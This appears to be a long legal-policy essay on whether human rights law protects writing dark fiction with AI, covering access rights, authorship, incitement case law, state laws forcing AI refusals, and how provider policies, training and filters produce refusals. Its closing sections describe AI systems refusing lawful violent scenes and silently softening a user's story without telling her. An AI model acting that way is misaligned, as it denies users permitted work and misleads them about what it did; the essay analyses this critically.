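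CESCR counts technological instruments among the benefits of scientific progress that Article 15(1)(b) protects, and information technology among the applications of science. It also names AI as a technology that could help people enjoy their rights or deepen inequality. It says the right includes entitlements as well as freedoms. A language model is an application of science, so a user could argue that her state must ensure she has access to one.

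The strength of that entitlement depends on how much a person needs the technology. States must give priority to applications that are "critical to the enjoyment of the right to health" and other social and cultural rights. For people who need other specific goods or services, CESCR asks only that the fruits of science be accessible and affordable "as far as possible". A vaccine easily qualifies as critical. Most novelists can write a massacre scene without AI, so for them an AI system is useful but not critical.

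General comment No. 21 supports the same conclusion. In it, CESCR holds that a state must provide "all that is necessary" when people cannot take part in cultural life for reasons outside their control. But its examples are things like legislation, school lessons in literature, and access to museums, libraries and theatres. CESCR wrote this list in 2009 and might well add software now, though it would still have to explain why a state should fund chatbots before libraries.

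Xanthaki goes a little further, recommending that governments, companies and civil society promote equitable access to AI tools and training for creators in the Global South. Such support is needed, as fewer than a third of people in developing countries have essential digital skills, compared with about 67 percent in developed ones, according to Global Issues. But an individual cannot enforce this recommendation.

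Article 15 gives most people the freedom to use the tools they have and a weak claim on the state to widen access over time. The ban on discrimination is firmer because it takes effect immediately. A government could probably decline to offer AI writing tools in its public libraries, but if it offered them, it could not exclude one ethnic group from using them. A right of access to a system would not by itself be a right to every text the system could produce.

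### Writers who cannot simply pick up a pencil

Suppose a man has had a stroke. He knows exactly what should happen in his novel, but he can type only a few words at a time and loses track of long sentences. An AI system turns his fragments into paragraphs, and he corrects them until they are right.

Article 30 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises disabled people's right to take part in cultural life on an equal basis with others. It also requires states to take measures to enable disabled people to develop and use their creative, artistic and intellectual potential. In General comment No. 25, CESCR asks states to ensure "reasonable accommodation", meaning adjustments for a particular person's needs that do not impose an undue burden, so that disabled people benefit from the products of scientific development.

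His claim to the tool itself is much stronger than the novelist's, because he cannot write at length for reasons outside his control, and CESCR says the state must provide in that situation. But most of what CESCR draws from Article 30 concerns disabled people as an audience, such as their access to films and theatres in accessible forms. A state might also meet its duty with dictation software or a paid assistant, if either worked well enough for him.

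His dependence is more serious when he writes dark fiction. If the novelist's AI system refuses the massacre scene, she can write it herself. He may not be able to, so his fiction may have to leave out whatever his system will not write. A law that forbade AI systems to produce violent scenes would burden him far more than her, and the state would have to justify that difference too. Xanthaki lists persons with disabilities among the groups that need particular attention, but does not discuss AI as a writing aid.

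People who write in a second language have a weaker case. A Somali nurse in Oslo might use an AI system to fix the prepositions in a crime novel she is writing in Norwegian. CESCR protects her right "to express oneself in the language of one's choice", and the ICESCR forbids discrimination based on language. Norway may not stop her from writing in Norwegian or in Somali. But the right to choose a language does not include a right to editing help, and no treaty rule on reasonable accommodation covers people just because they are less fluent.

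The tools also serve such writers unevenly. Xanthaki warns that automated translation tends to lose irony and sarcasm, and that it simplifies sentences and wears away regional speech. She adds that companies are slow to improve their tools in languages other than English because those languages make them less money. A writer who wants to stay in a minority language may therefore get less help than one moving into English. The loss of irony is a particular problem for dark fiction, because readers may take a contented murderer at face value.

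### The user as author, and the other authors

CESCR's *General Comment No. 17* (2006) limits the protection of authors' moral and material interests in Article 15(1)(c) to human beings, so neither an AI system nor a publishing company can claim it. It describes the works covered as "creations of the human mind". A user has a good argument that a chapter written with AI came from her mind if she shaped every scene, but a poor one if she only typed a one-line prompt.

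An author under this article has the right to be recognised as the creator of her work and to object to changes that would damage her honour or reputation. She also has a material interest in earning enough from her work to help her live adequately. States may protect that interest through one-off payments or temporary exclusive rights.

The right to object to changes might even apply when a system softens a text without telling the writer. Suppose the novelist finishes the chapter herself and asks the system only to correct the spelling, but it also removes the commander's good mood without telling her. CESCR says that states must stop third parties from distorting an author's work in ways that would harm her reputation. If she published the altered version without noticing, she could argue that her state should have given her a remedy. However, she would struggle to prove the harm, and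 a court would ask why she had not checked the chapter before publishing it.

Other authors hold the same right, and many have more at stake. AI companies have trained their models on people's work without permission. CESCR says states must prevent the unauthorised use of works that modern technology makes easy to copy, and suggests laws that require users of a work to inform the author and pay adequately. A state that lets providers train on a living writer's novels without paying may therefore be failing that writer under the same article that AI users invoke. IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice's *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* (2025) describes authors' interests as one of the two main concerns in the debate on AI and cultural rights, and criticises that debate as too narrow.

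The fear about income is reasonable, but the best-known figure should be treated with caution. Xanthaki cites a forecast that AI output could put 24 percent of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028. The forecast comes from the International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers, whose members collect royalties for artists and so have an interest in the result. Ethical Marketing News' *Creators face projected global revenue losses of up to 24% by 2028*, a repost of a UNESCO announcement, applies a similar figure to creators in general. Xanthaki gives no such estimate for novelists, but cites reports that writers and translators are finding less work and that some of the remaining work is checking machine output.

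The user can reply that all this bears on training and payment, not on what she may write. Xanthaki's proposed remedies support her, because a provider could comply with all of them and still write the massacre. They include asking permission before training, disclosing data sources, and a compensation fund financed by a tax on large AI platforms. CESCR also tells states not to unduly favour authors' private interests over the public's interest in access to their work.

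The reply does not cover copying. If three pages of the novelist's chapter turn out to be copied from another writer's war novel, that writer can object to the chapter as well as to the training. According to Sookman, a New York judge held in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that the plaintiffs had tenable claims that AI outputs themselves infringe copyright. The judge decided only whether the claims could go forward, so the ruling does not establish infringement.

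Payment for training data would not make up for all the lost income either, because authors also lose sales when cheap AI books compete with theirs. A gentle AI-written romance can take a sale from a human author as easily as a violent one can. Concern for authors' livelihoods might therefore justify labels, levies or grants for human work, but it cannot explain a rule against dark fiction in particular.

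### Why copyright is a different test

Under U.S. law, the novelist may not own the copyright in the chapter if she only wrote prompts. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output of currently available systems to make her its author. The Office regards prompts as conveying ideas, which copyright does not protect, while the system determines how to express them. She can still hold copyright in the parts she wrote herself or in her own creative changes to the output.

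Courts have settled that a work made by a machine alone can't be copyrighted, but not how much direction a writer must give an AI tool to qualify for copyright. Stephen Thaler sought copyright for a picture that he said a machine had made by itself. In 2023 a judge ruled against him, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright", as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* recounts. An appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*.

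Jason Allen's lawsuit might clarify whether prompting an AI image generator can count as authorship. According to court filings that Romano Law describes, Allen spent more than 100 hours refining prompts for Midjourney and produced hundreds of versions of his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The Copyright Office refused to register it. Allen argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the result. The government answers that he supplied ideas while the system made the expressive choices, and that he could have registered his own Photoshop work if he had disclaimed the rest (Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* sets out both arguments). The case was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Brumfiel (2026) reports in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could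 shape who owns AI art* that a separate dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that resembles a cartoon stick and was made with seven prompts, could help decide whether creators can own such characters at all.

Copyright lets one person stop others from copying a work, so there is good reason to ask what that person made. Freedom of expression limits what the state may do to a person, and it protects a bookseller who holds no copyright in the books she sells. A censor can ban a novel even when its copyright is undisputed. If Allen loses, he may still exhibit his picture, but he cannot use copyright to stop others from copying the parts the machine made.

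CESCR uses yet another test for authorship. It warns against equating intellectual property with the human right in Article 15(1)(c), and says that protection need not match existing copyright law. A user who fails the Copyright Office's test could therefore still be an author under the ICESCR, if the work is a creation of her mind. She could make that argument only against a state that has joined the treaty, and the United States has not.

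## When may a state restrict dark fiction, and does using AI change the answer?

A government that wants to ban the novelist's chapter will probably start with the commander. Because he is pleased with a massacre, a prosecutor could suggest that the novelist approves of massacres. Shaheed rejected that inference in her 2013 report on artistic freedom. She wrote that nobody should take a character's words for the novelist's own opinions, and that artists should be free to explore "the darker side of humanity" without being accused of promoting it.

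Shaheed argues that a work of art has more possible meanings than a factual statement, so any claim to know its message is extremely hard to prove. She also regards fiction as a crucial element of creative freedom, so a state that reads an invented murderer as a confession has misunderstood the creative activity it promised to respect. She asks judges to consider the nature of artistic creativity without judging its merit.

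The prosecutor's inference is even weaker when the novelist uses an AI system. If the system came up with the commander's joke about his boots, the joke is poor evidence even of what she finds funny. But she kept it, and if she publishes it, she is responsible for it as any author would be.

Fiction is still subject to the law. Shaheed wanted artists to be subject to the same general laws as everyone else. She also acknowledged that some songs had encouraged ethnic hatred and that broadcasting them had amplified a genocide, citing the Rwanda tribunal's case against Simon Bikindi. A state may restrict a particular work if the restriction passes the three-part test, but a hostile reading of the work is not enough evidence.

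### Offence and public morals

Many people who want to stop dark fiction find it disgusting. Article 19(3) does not list disgust as an aim that justifies restricting expression, and the right covers even deeply offensive expression, so a government that wants to restrict dark fiction for this reason will usually appeal to public morals.

The UN Human Rights Committee has narrowed that aim by requiring states that limit expression to protect morals to rely on "principles not deriving exclusively from a single tradition" and to apply them without discrimination. A government therefore cannot ban a novel for offending the majority's church. The committee also holds that blasphemy laws are incompatible with the ICCPR, except where the expression amounts to incitement to hatred under Article 20.

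Every moral tradition condemns the killing of villagers, but that doesn't mean they all condemn describing it, and several have sacred books that describe such killings at length. To restrict this chapter, the state would still need to show a direct and immediate connection between it and some threat. The concern that readers may become coarser doesn't meet that standard.

Evidence of harm to readers would help a state justify restricting dark fiction, but Shaheed found little. She quoted the view that studies of sexual and violent content and its effects on children are "ambiguous, disparate and modest in their results". The quotation is well over a decade old and comes from a book against censorship, so it should not settle the matter. But the state has the burden of proof, and ambiguous studies are not enough to meet it.

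Shaheed accepted that states may regulate what children can access unsupervised, but she worried that governments use protecting children as a reason to keep works from adults. She also borrowed a distinction between expression that is criminal, expression that may justify a civil suit or an administrative penalty, and expression that breaks no law but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. Most dark fiction that upsets people belongs in the third category, so critics can attack it and bookshops can decline to stock it, but the police should not act against it.

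### Incitement to hatred

Article 20(2) of the ICCPR requires states to outlaw "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. If the commander spends six pages expressing contempt for the villagers because of their religion, a government might claim that it has to ban the chapter.

The UN Human Rights Committee holds that a law based on Article 20 must also pass the three-part test in Article 19(3), and that the duty to prohibit expression covers only the specific forms that Article 20 describes.

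The fullest guidance on where incitement begins is the Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted in Morocco on 5 October 2012 after workshops on four continents. It appears as an appendix to OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The plan is not binding. For expression that a state wants to treat as a crime, the experts proposed six factors:

- the context, meaning the social and political situation when the speech was made and spread;
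- the speaker's standing with the audience;
- intent, for which negligence and recklessness are not enough;
- content and form, including how provocative and direct the speech was, its style, and the arguments in it;
- the extent of the speech, such as its reach, its frequency and whether the audience had the means to act;
- the likelihood of harm, including how imminent it was.

The novelist's best protection is her intent. The experts reasoned that Article 20 uses the words "advocacy" and "incitement", so merely circulating hateful material is not an offence under it. For definitions they cited the Camden Principles, standards that ARTICLE 19 prepared, under which advocacy requires an intention to promote hatred publicly towards the target group. A novelist who gives a character hateful opinions to show readers how such a man thinks does not have that intention. She is also not promoting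 anything publicly while the chapter stays on her computer.

The "content and form" factor lets a court treat fiction as fiction. Shaheed read "form" as implicitly including the form of art, although the experts did not mention novels. A judge applying the factor should ask who is speaking in the text, to whom, and whether the reader is being urged to do anything. The commander shaves, worries about his boots and feels well, all without addressing the reader. If he told the reader why the people across the river should be next, and those people were a real minority in a country already at war, the chapter would be much closer to what a state may restrict.

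Artistic form does not always help the defendant. A song can be better propaganda than a pamphlet because people remember songs and sing them together. A propagandist can also have a character make a plain call to murder, then claim to have written a story. This factor concerns how the work functions, and some works function as incitement.

Using AI changes the facts considered under these factors more than the factors themselves. Suppose a man uses an AI system to write two hundred short stories in which members of a local minority poison the wells, and posts them to neighbourhood groups during a week of riots. The system made the campaign easy to produce, but its extent and timing still count against him, as does his evident purpose. Suppose another man has a program publish stories automatically without reading them, and one turns out to be vicious. He has been careless, perhaps reckless,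 but by the experts' reasoning he has not committed the offence in Article 20. A state could still respond with a milder measure, such as ordering the story taken down, if that passed the ordinary test.

### Four European decisions

Most international decisions on art come from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and artists have lost a good number of them. *Artistic expression* (2025), a summary by the court's registry that does not bind the judges, collects several dozen. The court applies Article 10 of the European Convention, which resembles Article 19. The important difference is that the court allows governments a "margin of appreciation", some latitude in deciding whether a restriction is necessary. The UN Human Rights Committee expressly declines to apply that standard to freedom of expression.

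#### Poems of rebellion

Hüseyin Karataş, a psychologist in Istanbul, published a book of poems about Kurdish uprisings in November 1991. One speaker invites the reader "to freedom, to death" in the mountains, and another says the young Kurd shall take vengeance. In 1993 a security court convicted Karataş of separatist propaganda, sentenced him to twenty months in prison and a fine, and confiscated the book. After a change in the law, the court cut the prison term to a little over thirteen months but more than doubled the fine. Karataş had argued that one of the passages was a quotation and did not reflect his opinions, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Karataş v. Turkey* (1999).

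The judges conceded that the poems, taken literally, might incite readers to hatred, revolt and violence. They nevertheless found a violation of Article 10. Karataş was a private individual writing poetry, which reaches few people. Given the work's artistic nature and limited impact, the judges considered it "less a call to an uprising than an expression of deep distress". They also noted that the Turkish court had punished him mostly for calling a region Kurdistan and glorifying its rebellions, and they were struck by the length of his sentence.

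The question was close. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined such complaints first, had voted by 26 to 6 that Turkey had not violated Article 10. Four dissenting judges at the European Court of Human Rights said the poems "exhort readers to armed violence" and objected to the majority's reliance on how few people read poetry.

The dissenters had a point about readership, since a few armed men are a more dangerous audience than many commuters. But the majority also considered the purpose of the poems, and its reasoning on that point would help the novelist, whose chapter does not call for any action. In 2005 the court used almost the same reasoning in *Alınak v. Turkey*, a case even closer to hers, which concerned a novel about a real massacre in a Kurdish village. *Artistic Freedom from the Perspective of International Human Rights Law* (Macedo, 2024) recounts that the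 judges accepted that some passages were very hostile in tone, but read them as expressing distress at tragic events and again found a violation.

#### Paintings open to everyone

The Swiss authorities confiscated three paintings by Josef Felix Müller that showed sex and bestiality, and fined him and the exhibition's organisers. In *Müller and Others v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of their freedom of expression. The exhibition was open to the public without an admission charge or an age limit, and the judges thought national authorities were better placed than an international court to decide what morals required.

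Macedo criticises the court for accepting that the paintings offended "a person of normal sensitivity" without explaining what counts as normal. The criticism is fair, because a standard based on the average person tends to reproduce that person's existing dislikes. The ruling also depends heavily on the margin of appreciation. A government defending a similar ban before the UN committee would have to prove that confiscation was the least intrusive measure, even though a sign on the door and an age limit would have warned most visitors.

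The European Court of Human Rights has since become less willing to accept total bans. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that in 2010 the court ruled against Turkey over a novel that belonged to the European literary heritage, because it considered the heavy fine and the seizure of copies disproportionate. By its own account, the court held in 2016 that Turkey should not have seized a whole magazine issue over an article on pornography, since an age restriction or a warning might have been enough.

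#### A novel about a living politician

Mathieu Lindon's *Jean-Marie Le Pen on Trial*, published in August 1998, is a novel (European Court of Human Rights, *Lindon, Otchakovsky-Laurens and July v. France*, 2007) about the real leader of France's far-right National Front. Its invented trial drew on two real murders by party militants, and the book is about how far Le Pen was to blame for them. The Human Rights Law Centre's *To What Extent is it Acceptable to Limit Freedom of Expression* describes the trial as a vehicle for direct criticism of him.

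Le Pen and his party sued. The French courts convicted Lindon and his publisher of defamation and ordered Lindon to pay damages, according to JURIST's *Europe rights court upholds defamation conviction of French author* (2007). The European judges upheld the convictions. When a work mixes reality and fiction, the court asks whether the judgments about real people have a sufficient basis in fact. The majority thought some of Lindon's did not.

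Four judges, Rozakis, Bratza and colleagues (2007), dissented on this point in *Lindon, Otchakovsky-Laurens and July v. France*. They noted that the case had narrowed, since Le Pen's side had complained of six passages and the Paris criminal court found only four of them defamatory. If trained judges cannot agree which passages of a novel defame someone, a novelist will have trouble knowing in advance.

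Lindon's case might have gone differently under the ICCPR. The UN Human Rights Committee says that defamation laws should not apply to expression that by its nature cannot be verified, and it gives particular weight to uninhibited debate about politicians. An accusation made in an invented trial is at least partly unverifiable. But such a novel can lead readers to believe something false about a real person, and Article 19(3) lists protecting reputation as a ground for restricting expression. The novelist avoids this problem if she invents her commander and his village.

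#### A cartoon about a terrorist attack

In *Leroy v. France* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a penalty for a cartoon about the September 11 attacks. It held that satire may exaggerate and provoke but may not glorify terrorism. According to the court's summary, the cartoon had a limited impact, but the judges accepted that it could provoke reactions and plausibly affect public order in a particular region.

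This is the decision a government would most like to use against dark fiction, because "glorifying" can be read broadly. A story about a contented murderer could seem to glorify murder. The UN committee asks states to define offences such as "praising" and "glorifying" terrorism clearly, so that they do not restrict expression more than necessary. A cartoon that presents a real attack as welcome, soon after it happened, also differs from a story whose narrator is contented in a way most readers will find horrible. They differ in what the audience is meant to admire, which a court can misjudge.

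In decisions favoring artists, courts have repeatedly considered that the work was plainly art and that few people would see it. AI can weaken the second consideration. A state could argue that courts should stop treating fiction as a minority taste when one person can produce a thousand stories in an afternoon and send them to millions. That argument is reasonable when applied to that person, but it doesn't apply to someone who uses the same system to write one novel, which will have as few readers as novels usually do.

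### Censorship before publication

In all four European cases, the state acted after the artist had shown the work to somebody. Chile acted earlier, under a system of film censorship provided for in its constitution. The official classification council cleared Martin Scorsese's *The Last Temptation of Christ* for viewers over 18, but a group challenged the decision on religious grounds, according to Quimbee's *Bustos v. Chile*. The Santiago Court of Appeals annulled the clearance in January 1997 and the Supreme Court upheld that judgment in June, according to Loyola Law School's *Last Temptation of Christ (Olmedo Bustos et al.) v. Chile*, so adults in Chile could not see the film in a cinema.

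The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Chile on 5 February 2001. Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights forbids prior censorship, so the state may hold people liable for what they publish but may not stop them from publishing it. The only exception allows the law to regulate access to public entertainment in order to protect children and adolescents. The age limit of 18 therefore complied with the convention, but the ban on the film did not. Macedo points out that the court also treated the ban as a violation of the public's right to see the film.

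In November 1996, in *Wingrove v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights had accepted a complete ban on a short video that mixed sex with a Christian subject. It held that a warning on the box would not have been enough. The Inter-American Court reached the opposite result on similar facts, mainly because the American Convention has a clause on prior censorship and the European Convention does not.

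The ICCPR has no such clause either. Shaheed nevertheless concluded that prior censorship is, in principle, contrary to international standards. She relied on another special rapporteur's view that censorship bodies should not exist in any country, and on CESCR's demand that states abolish censorship in the arts. She took a broad definition of the practice from a group of artists in Singapore, which includes banning content, prohibiting its presentation, and "preventing its creators from working towards its realisation".

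She allowed one exception, for an imminent threat of grave and irreparable harm to human life or property. Even then, the artist must be able to appeal to an independent body. Requiring official clearance for every work would be unacceptable whatever the purpose, because the damage to creativity would far outweigh the benefit. For everything else, she preferred that a court impose liability afterwards, and only when the three-part test requires it.

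This preference makes practical sense because once a work is public, the state and the defendant can both point to evidence of what it did or did not cause. Before publication, an official can only predict the effects, and that official will be blamed if a permitted work causes trouble but will hear no complaints about works that nobody saw.

Classification is Shaheed's main alternative. A public body rates a film or game, parents can act on the rating, and adults can watch or play what they like. She thought these bodies should be independent, include people from the arts, publish their criteria and allow appeals, because a rating that no cinema will accept works much like a ban.

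### A law that makes the system refuse

Suppose a parliament bans AI systems from producing depictions of mass killing. A novelist may still write one by hand, and no official will read her draft. But if she asks an AI system for such a chapter, it will decline because the law requires the provider to make it do so.

The government could defend the rule as a product safety measure and compare it to the features that stop colour copiers from reproducing banknotes, which few people would call censorship. It could add that she has other ways to express herself. The Strasbourg court has sometimes given weight to that argument. In *Sinkova v. Ukraine* (2018), the judges thought that a performer who had fried eggs over the flame of a war memorial could have protested in another way.

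The copier is a poor comparison because almost nobody may lawfully make a counterfeit banknote, which is an identifiable thing, whereas scenes of mass killing, like those in the *Iliad*, are lawful to write, print and sell. The law in this example would stop people from using a tool to make something they are entitled to make. That fits the last part of Shaheed's definition almost exactly, since it prevents a creator from working towards the realisation of a work. She also wrote that restrictions can begin at the development of the idea, which is roughly the stage the novelist had reached when the system declined the request.

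Calling this law prior censorship in the full sense may still be an exaggeration, because it removes only one way of writing a work, while a classic censor can keep the work from being published at all. The law is an obstacle for the novelist, but it may amount to a ban for a writer who depends on the system because of a disability.

Whether the law counts as prior censorship matters most under the American Convention, which forbids prior censorship by name. Under the ICCPR, the state has to pass the three-part test either way, and this law would probably fail. "Depictions of mass killing" is vague enough to cover a school essay on Srebrenica. Providers facing fines will block anything that might fall under the ban, and the OSCE declaration warns that automated moderation can lead to excessive removal and censorship. It is also unclear what threat the law addresses. If the fear is incitement,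 banning a theme would block far more harmless drafts than inciting ones, and would not stop anyone from writing incitement without AI.

The six Rabat factors show why this problem is hard to solve through engineering. A judge looking at a published story can examine the speaker's standing, the size of the audience and the state of the country when it was published. When an AI system generates the story, most of these facts don't exist yet. The system has only the request and perhaps a claim about its purpose. A law that requires the system to judge incitement at this point forces it to decide without most of the relevant facts.

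General comment No. 34 supports the same conclusion. In it, the UN Human Rights Committee says that restrictions on websites and other internet-based systems should generally be content-specific, and that generic bans on the operation of certain systems are incompatible with Article 19(3). The Committee was writing about systems for spreading information, so the passage covers AI writing tools only by analogy. But the analogy is close, because in both cases the state acts on an intermediary to control what people can say.

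A narrower law could be permissible. If a state has already properly made a specific kind of text unlawful for anyone to produce, it may forbid AI providers to produce it too, because that applies an existing limit to a new tool. But it may not ban more subjects for people who write with AI than for people who write without it, unless it can show that the AI itself creates the additional danger. Fiction that sexualises children or contains working instructions for a weapon raises separate questions.

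### Laws that already reach creative AI use

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, meaning a convincing false image, recording or video, to disclose that it is artificial. The maker of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work" need only disclose that the work contains a deepfake, in a manner that does not spoil its display or enjoyment. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and set August 2026 as the date for this provision to apply.

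The paragraph also covers text, but only if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. A war novel is not that kind of text, so this article wouldn't require the novelist to label her chapter if she published it in Paris. The rule is a mild restriction on art. It forbids no subject, and its aim is plausible, since deepfakes can damage reputations and deceive voters. Its weak point is the word "evidently", because some fiction works by pretending to be real, such as a film made of supposedly recovered footage, and its maker can't be sure how a regulator will read it.

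A 2024 California law went further, restricting deceptive AI-made election content and requiring parody to carry a disclaimer as large as the largest text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, sued. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 because he found it suppressed much more speech than necessary. He struck it down in August 2025.

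Mendez applied the First Amendment, but the three-part test leads to a similar result. The UN Human Rights Committee includes the right to vote among the rights of others that a state may protect by restricting expression, as long as the restriction does not impede political debate. California therefore had a legitimate aim, but its restriction was not necessary, because a disclaimer that fills the screen destroys the joke. Under the OSCE declaration, states should ensure that their responses to AI do not suppress satire or political commentary.

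China regulates the content directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers of services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that, among other things, incites subversion or promotes violence or obscenity. The measures leave room for separate state rules on literary and artistic creation, so they do not exempt art. They are close to the imaginary law on mass killing but cover more subjects.

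Such rules would fail the first step of the test under Article 19 of the ICCPR, because nobody can tell from the phrase "core socialist values" whether a given chapter is allowed, and the authorities can read it as they please. China is bound by the ICESCR but not the ICCPR, so its government could invoke the general welfare to justify them. It would still have to reconcile the rules with CESCR's position on censorship.

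Chinese courts have also punished developers. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit. The material was users' sexual conversations with the app's characters. The developers appealed, and a higher court heard the appeal in January 2026. A state can have a good reason to keep such an app away from children. But if the users were adults who wanted these conversations and showed them to nobody else, it is hard to say whom the prison sentences protected, and Shaheed would use criminal punishment only as a last resort.

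Britain and Australia have focused on restricting access by age. Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, requires age checks for online pornography but exempts text-only pornography, so the requirement does not affect most written fiction. In 2025, Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes that extend age checks, from March 2026, to chatbots that can produce sexual and certain other harmful material.

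An age check is much easier to justify than a ban. It resembles the classification that Shaheed recommended, and the European Court of Human Rights has several times treated age limits as the milder measure that a state should have chosen. But a state cannot justify every restriction as protecting children. In *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), a case about a book of fairy tales, the court held that shielding children from information about same-sex relationships was not a legitimate aim.

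Checking ages costs money and drives some users away, so a provider may decide it is simpler to block the material for everyone. A law meant to stop a 13-year-old from reading something would then also stop a 50-year-old from writing it. Shaheed asked states to ensure that rules about children do not disproportionately restrict adults, so a government that sees this happening should change the rule. It could, for example, make clear that a provider with a working age check complies with the law.

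## What dark fiction do AI systems refuse to write?

A provider can decline to write a scene that no law forbids, often without giving a useful reason. When the novelist asked for her militia commander, the refusal could have come from the provider's written policy, its training of the model, a separate filter, or another company whose app she was using. Her options depend on which it was, and she usually has no way to find out.

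### How a refusal comes about

The provider first writes a policy on what its models should do, and then has to train them to follow it. OpenAI publishes a long one, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior."

In training, people rate sample answers, and the provider adjusts the model until it tends to give the kind of answer they preferred. The model then refuses out of a learned tendency rather than by looking up a rule. Small changes of wording can trigger a refusal, and a scene that the model writes one day may be refused the next. Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) add in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* that providers treat these ratings as the values of a global community, and that the training ignores who will read a text and in what setting. The same preferences therefore apply to a joke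 for a late-night club and an answer to a child's homework question.

Many providers also run a filter, a separate program that sorts text into categories such as violence or self-harm. It can check the user's request before the model starts, or the model's answer before the user gets it. A filter that checks one passage at a time can't take the rest of the novel into account, including a later chapter in which the commander is hanged.

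Users often reach a model through another company's app, and that company can add its own instructions. For example, a company that sells a writing app to schools might tell the model to keep violence out of every story. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to keep the text of such instructions private by default. A user whose request is refused may therefore blame OpenAI for a rule that the app's maker set.

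Providers can also act against a user's account. OpenAI mentions blocking specific requests and monitoring for unusual activity. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) found in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* that the image generator Midjourney was particularly hard to test, because people who repeatedly entered flagged prompts risked a ban. A crime writer who rewords a request for the same murder scene eight times could look much like someone trying to get around the rules.

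### Refusal, softening and deletion

When a system openly refuses to write a scene, the novelist at least knows to write it herself or try another system. It is more disconcerting when the model writes the scene and a filter then removes it from the screen after she has begun to read.

Riccio and colleagues catalogued the equivalents for pictures. Most often, the system rejected the prompt. Next most often, it made the images but classed them as unsafe and withheld them. Microsoft's version of the image generator DALL-E 3 also sometimes returned blurred pictures, or fewer than the usual four. A user who did not know the usual number would not have realised that any were missing.

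Silent softening is the same problem in text. When the model makes the commander remorseful, the novelist may conclude that the model writes badly or that her prompt was unclear, and spend an hour rewording the prompt.

A model can also tell the user that it is softening the content. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model should reply that it can't write sexually explicit content and then offer a version that is "non-graphic but still steamy". OpenAI uses the term "safe completions" for answers of this general kind, which help as far as the rules permit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two of its models, has separate sections on safe completions for users in general and for users under 18.

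OpenAI's rules weigh against softening a story silently. When a higher-level instruction materially changes an answer, the model must not apply it quietly in a way that misleads the user. In the company's example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how many miles away the sun is. The model should mention that it can't answer in miles before it gives the distance in kilometres. By the same reasoning, a model that has made the commander sorry should say so. The rules make an exception for instructions that the business has marked as confidential, so a business would have some room to soften stories in secret.

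The company has since put more weight on openness. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The newest version, from October 2026, includes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The warning applies to all kinds of help, and the remorseful commander is a fairly good example of what it describes.

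### What OpenAI's rules allow in a story

OpenAI published that newest version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values it is arranged around: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts line by line, reports that the absolute prohibitions are unchanged, and calls the two versions "philosophically and practically similar". The rules below come from the October 2025 version, so some of their wording may have changed.

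By default, OpenAI's models should decline all the material in this table. The rules differ in whether they allow an exception for artistic purposes and whether the model may still edit a passage the user supplies.

| Material | Exception for art? | May the model edit the user's own text? |
|---|---|---|
| Erotica, non-consensual sex, extreme gore | Yes, where the context makes it appropriate | Yes |
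| Detailed instructions for making weapons or drugs | No | Yes, without improving dangerous details |
| Praise for violent extremist movements | None stated | The editing rule gives no exemption |
| Hateful content about a protected group | None stated | The editing rule gives no exemption |
| Encouragement of self-harm | None stated | The editing rule gives no exemption |
| Sexual content involving minors | No | The editing rule gives no exemption |

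The table omits ordinary violence because OpenAI restricts only extreme gore, with an exception for art. The scene in which the commander shaves while his men massacre a village breaks no rule about violence, so an OpenAI model that refused it for being violent would depart from the company's policy.

The rule on sex is harder to apply. OpenAI permits explicit material in artistic contexts but still expects the model to tone down the story about the train. Asking for fiction is evidently not enough to create an artistic context. OpenAI doesn't explain what would be enough, so a literary novelist can't tell from the rule whether the model will write an explicit scene for her book.

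Hateful content causes the most trouble for fiction told from a character's point of view. OpenAI's models may depict it "from an objective point of view" if the context is critical, analytical or educational, but the novelist chose the commander's point of view because it is not objective. In the same document, OpenAI also tells its models to help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view. The two instructions seem to conflict when the commander explains why he despises the villagers' religion. The rule on hatred takes precedence, and users cannot override it. A reader could sensibly reconcile the two on the grounds that a character's contempt does not target anybody real, but a model could still learn to refuse such scenes.

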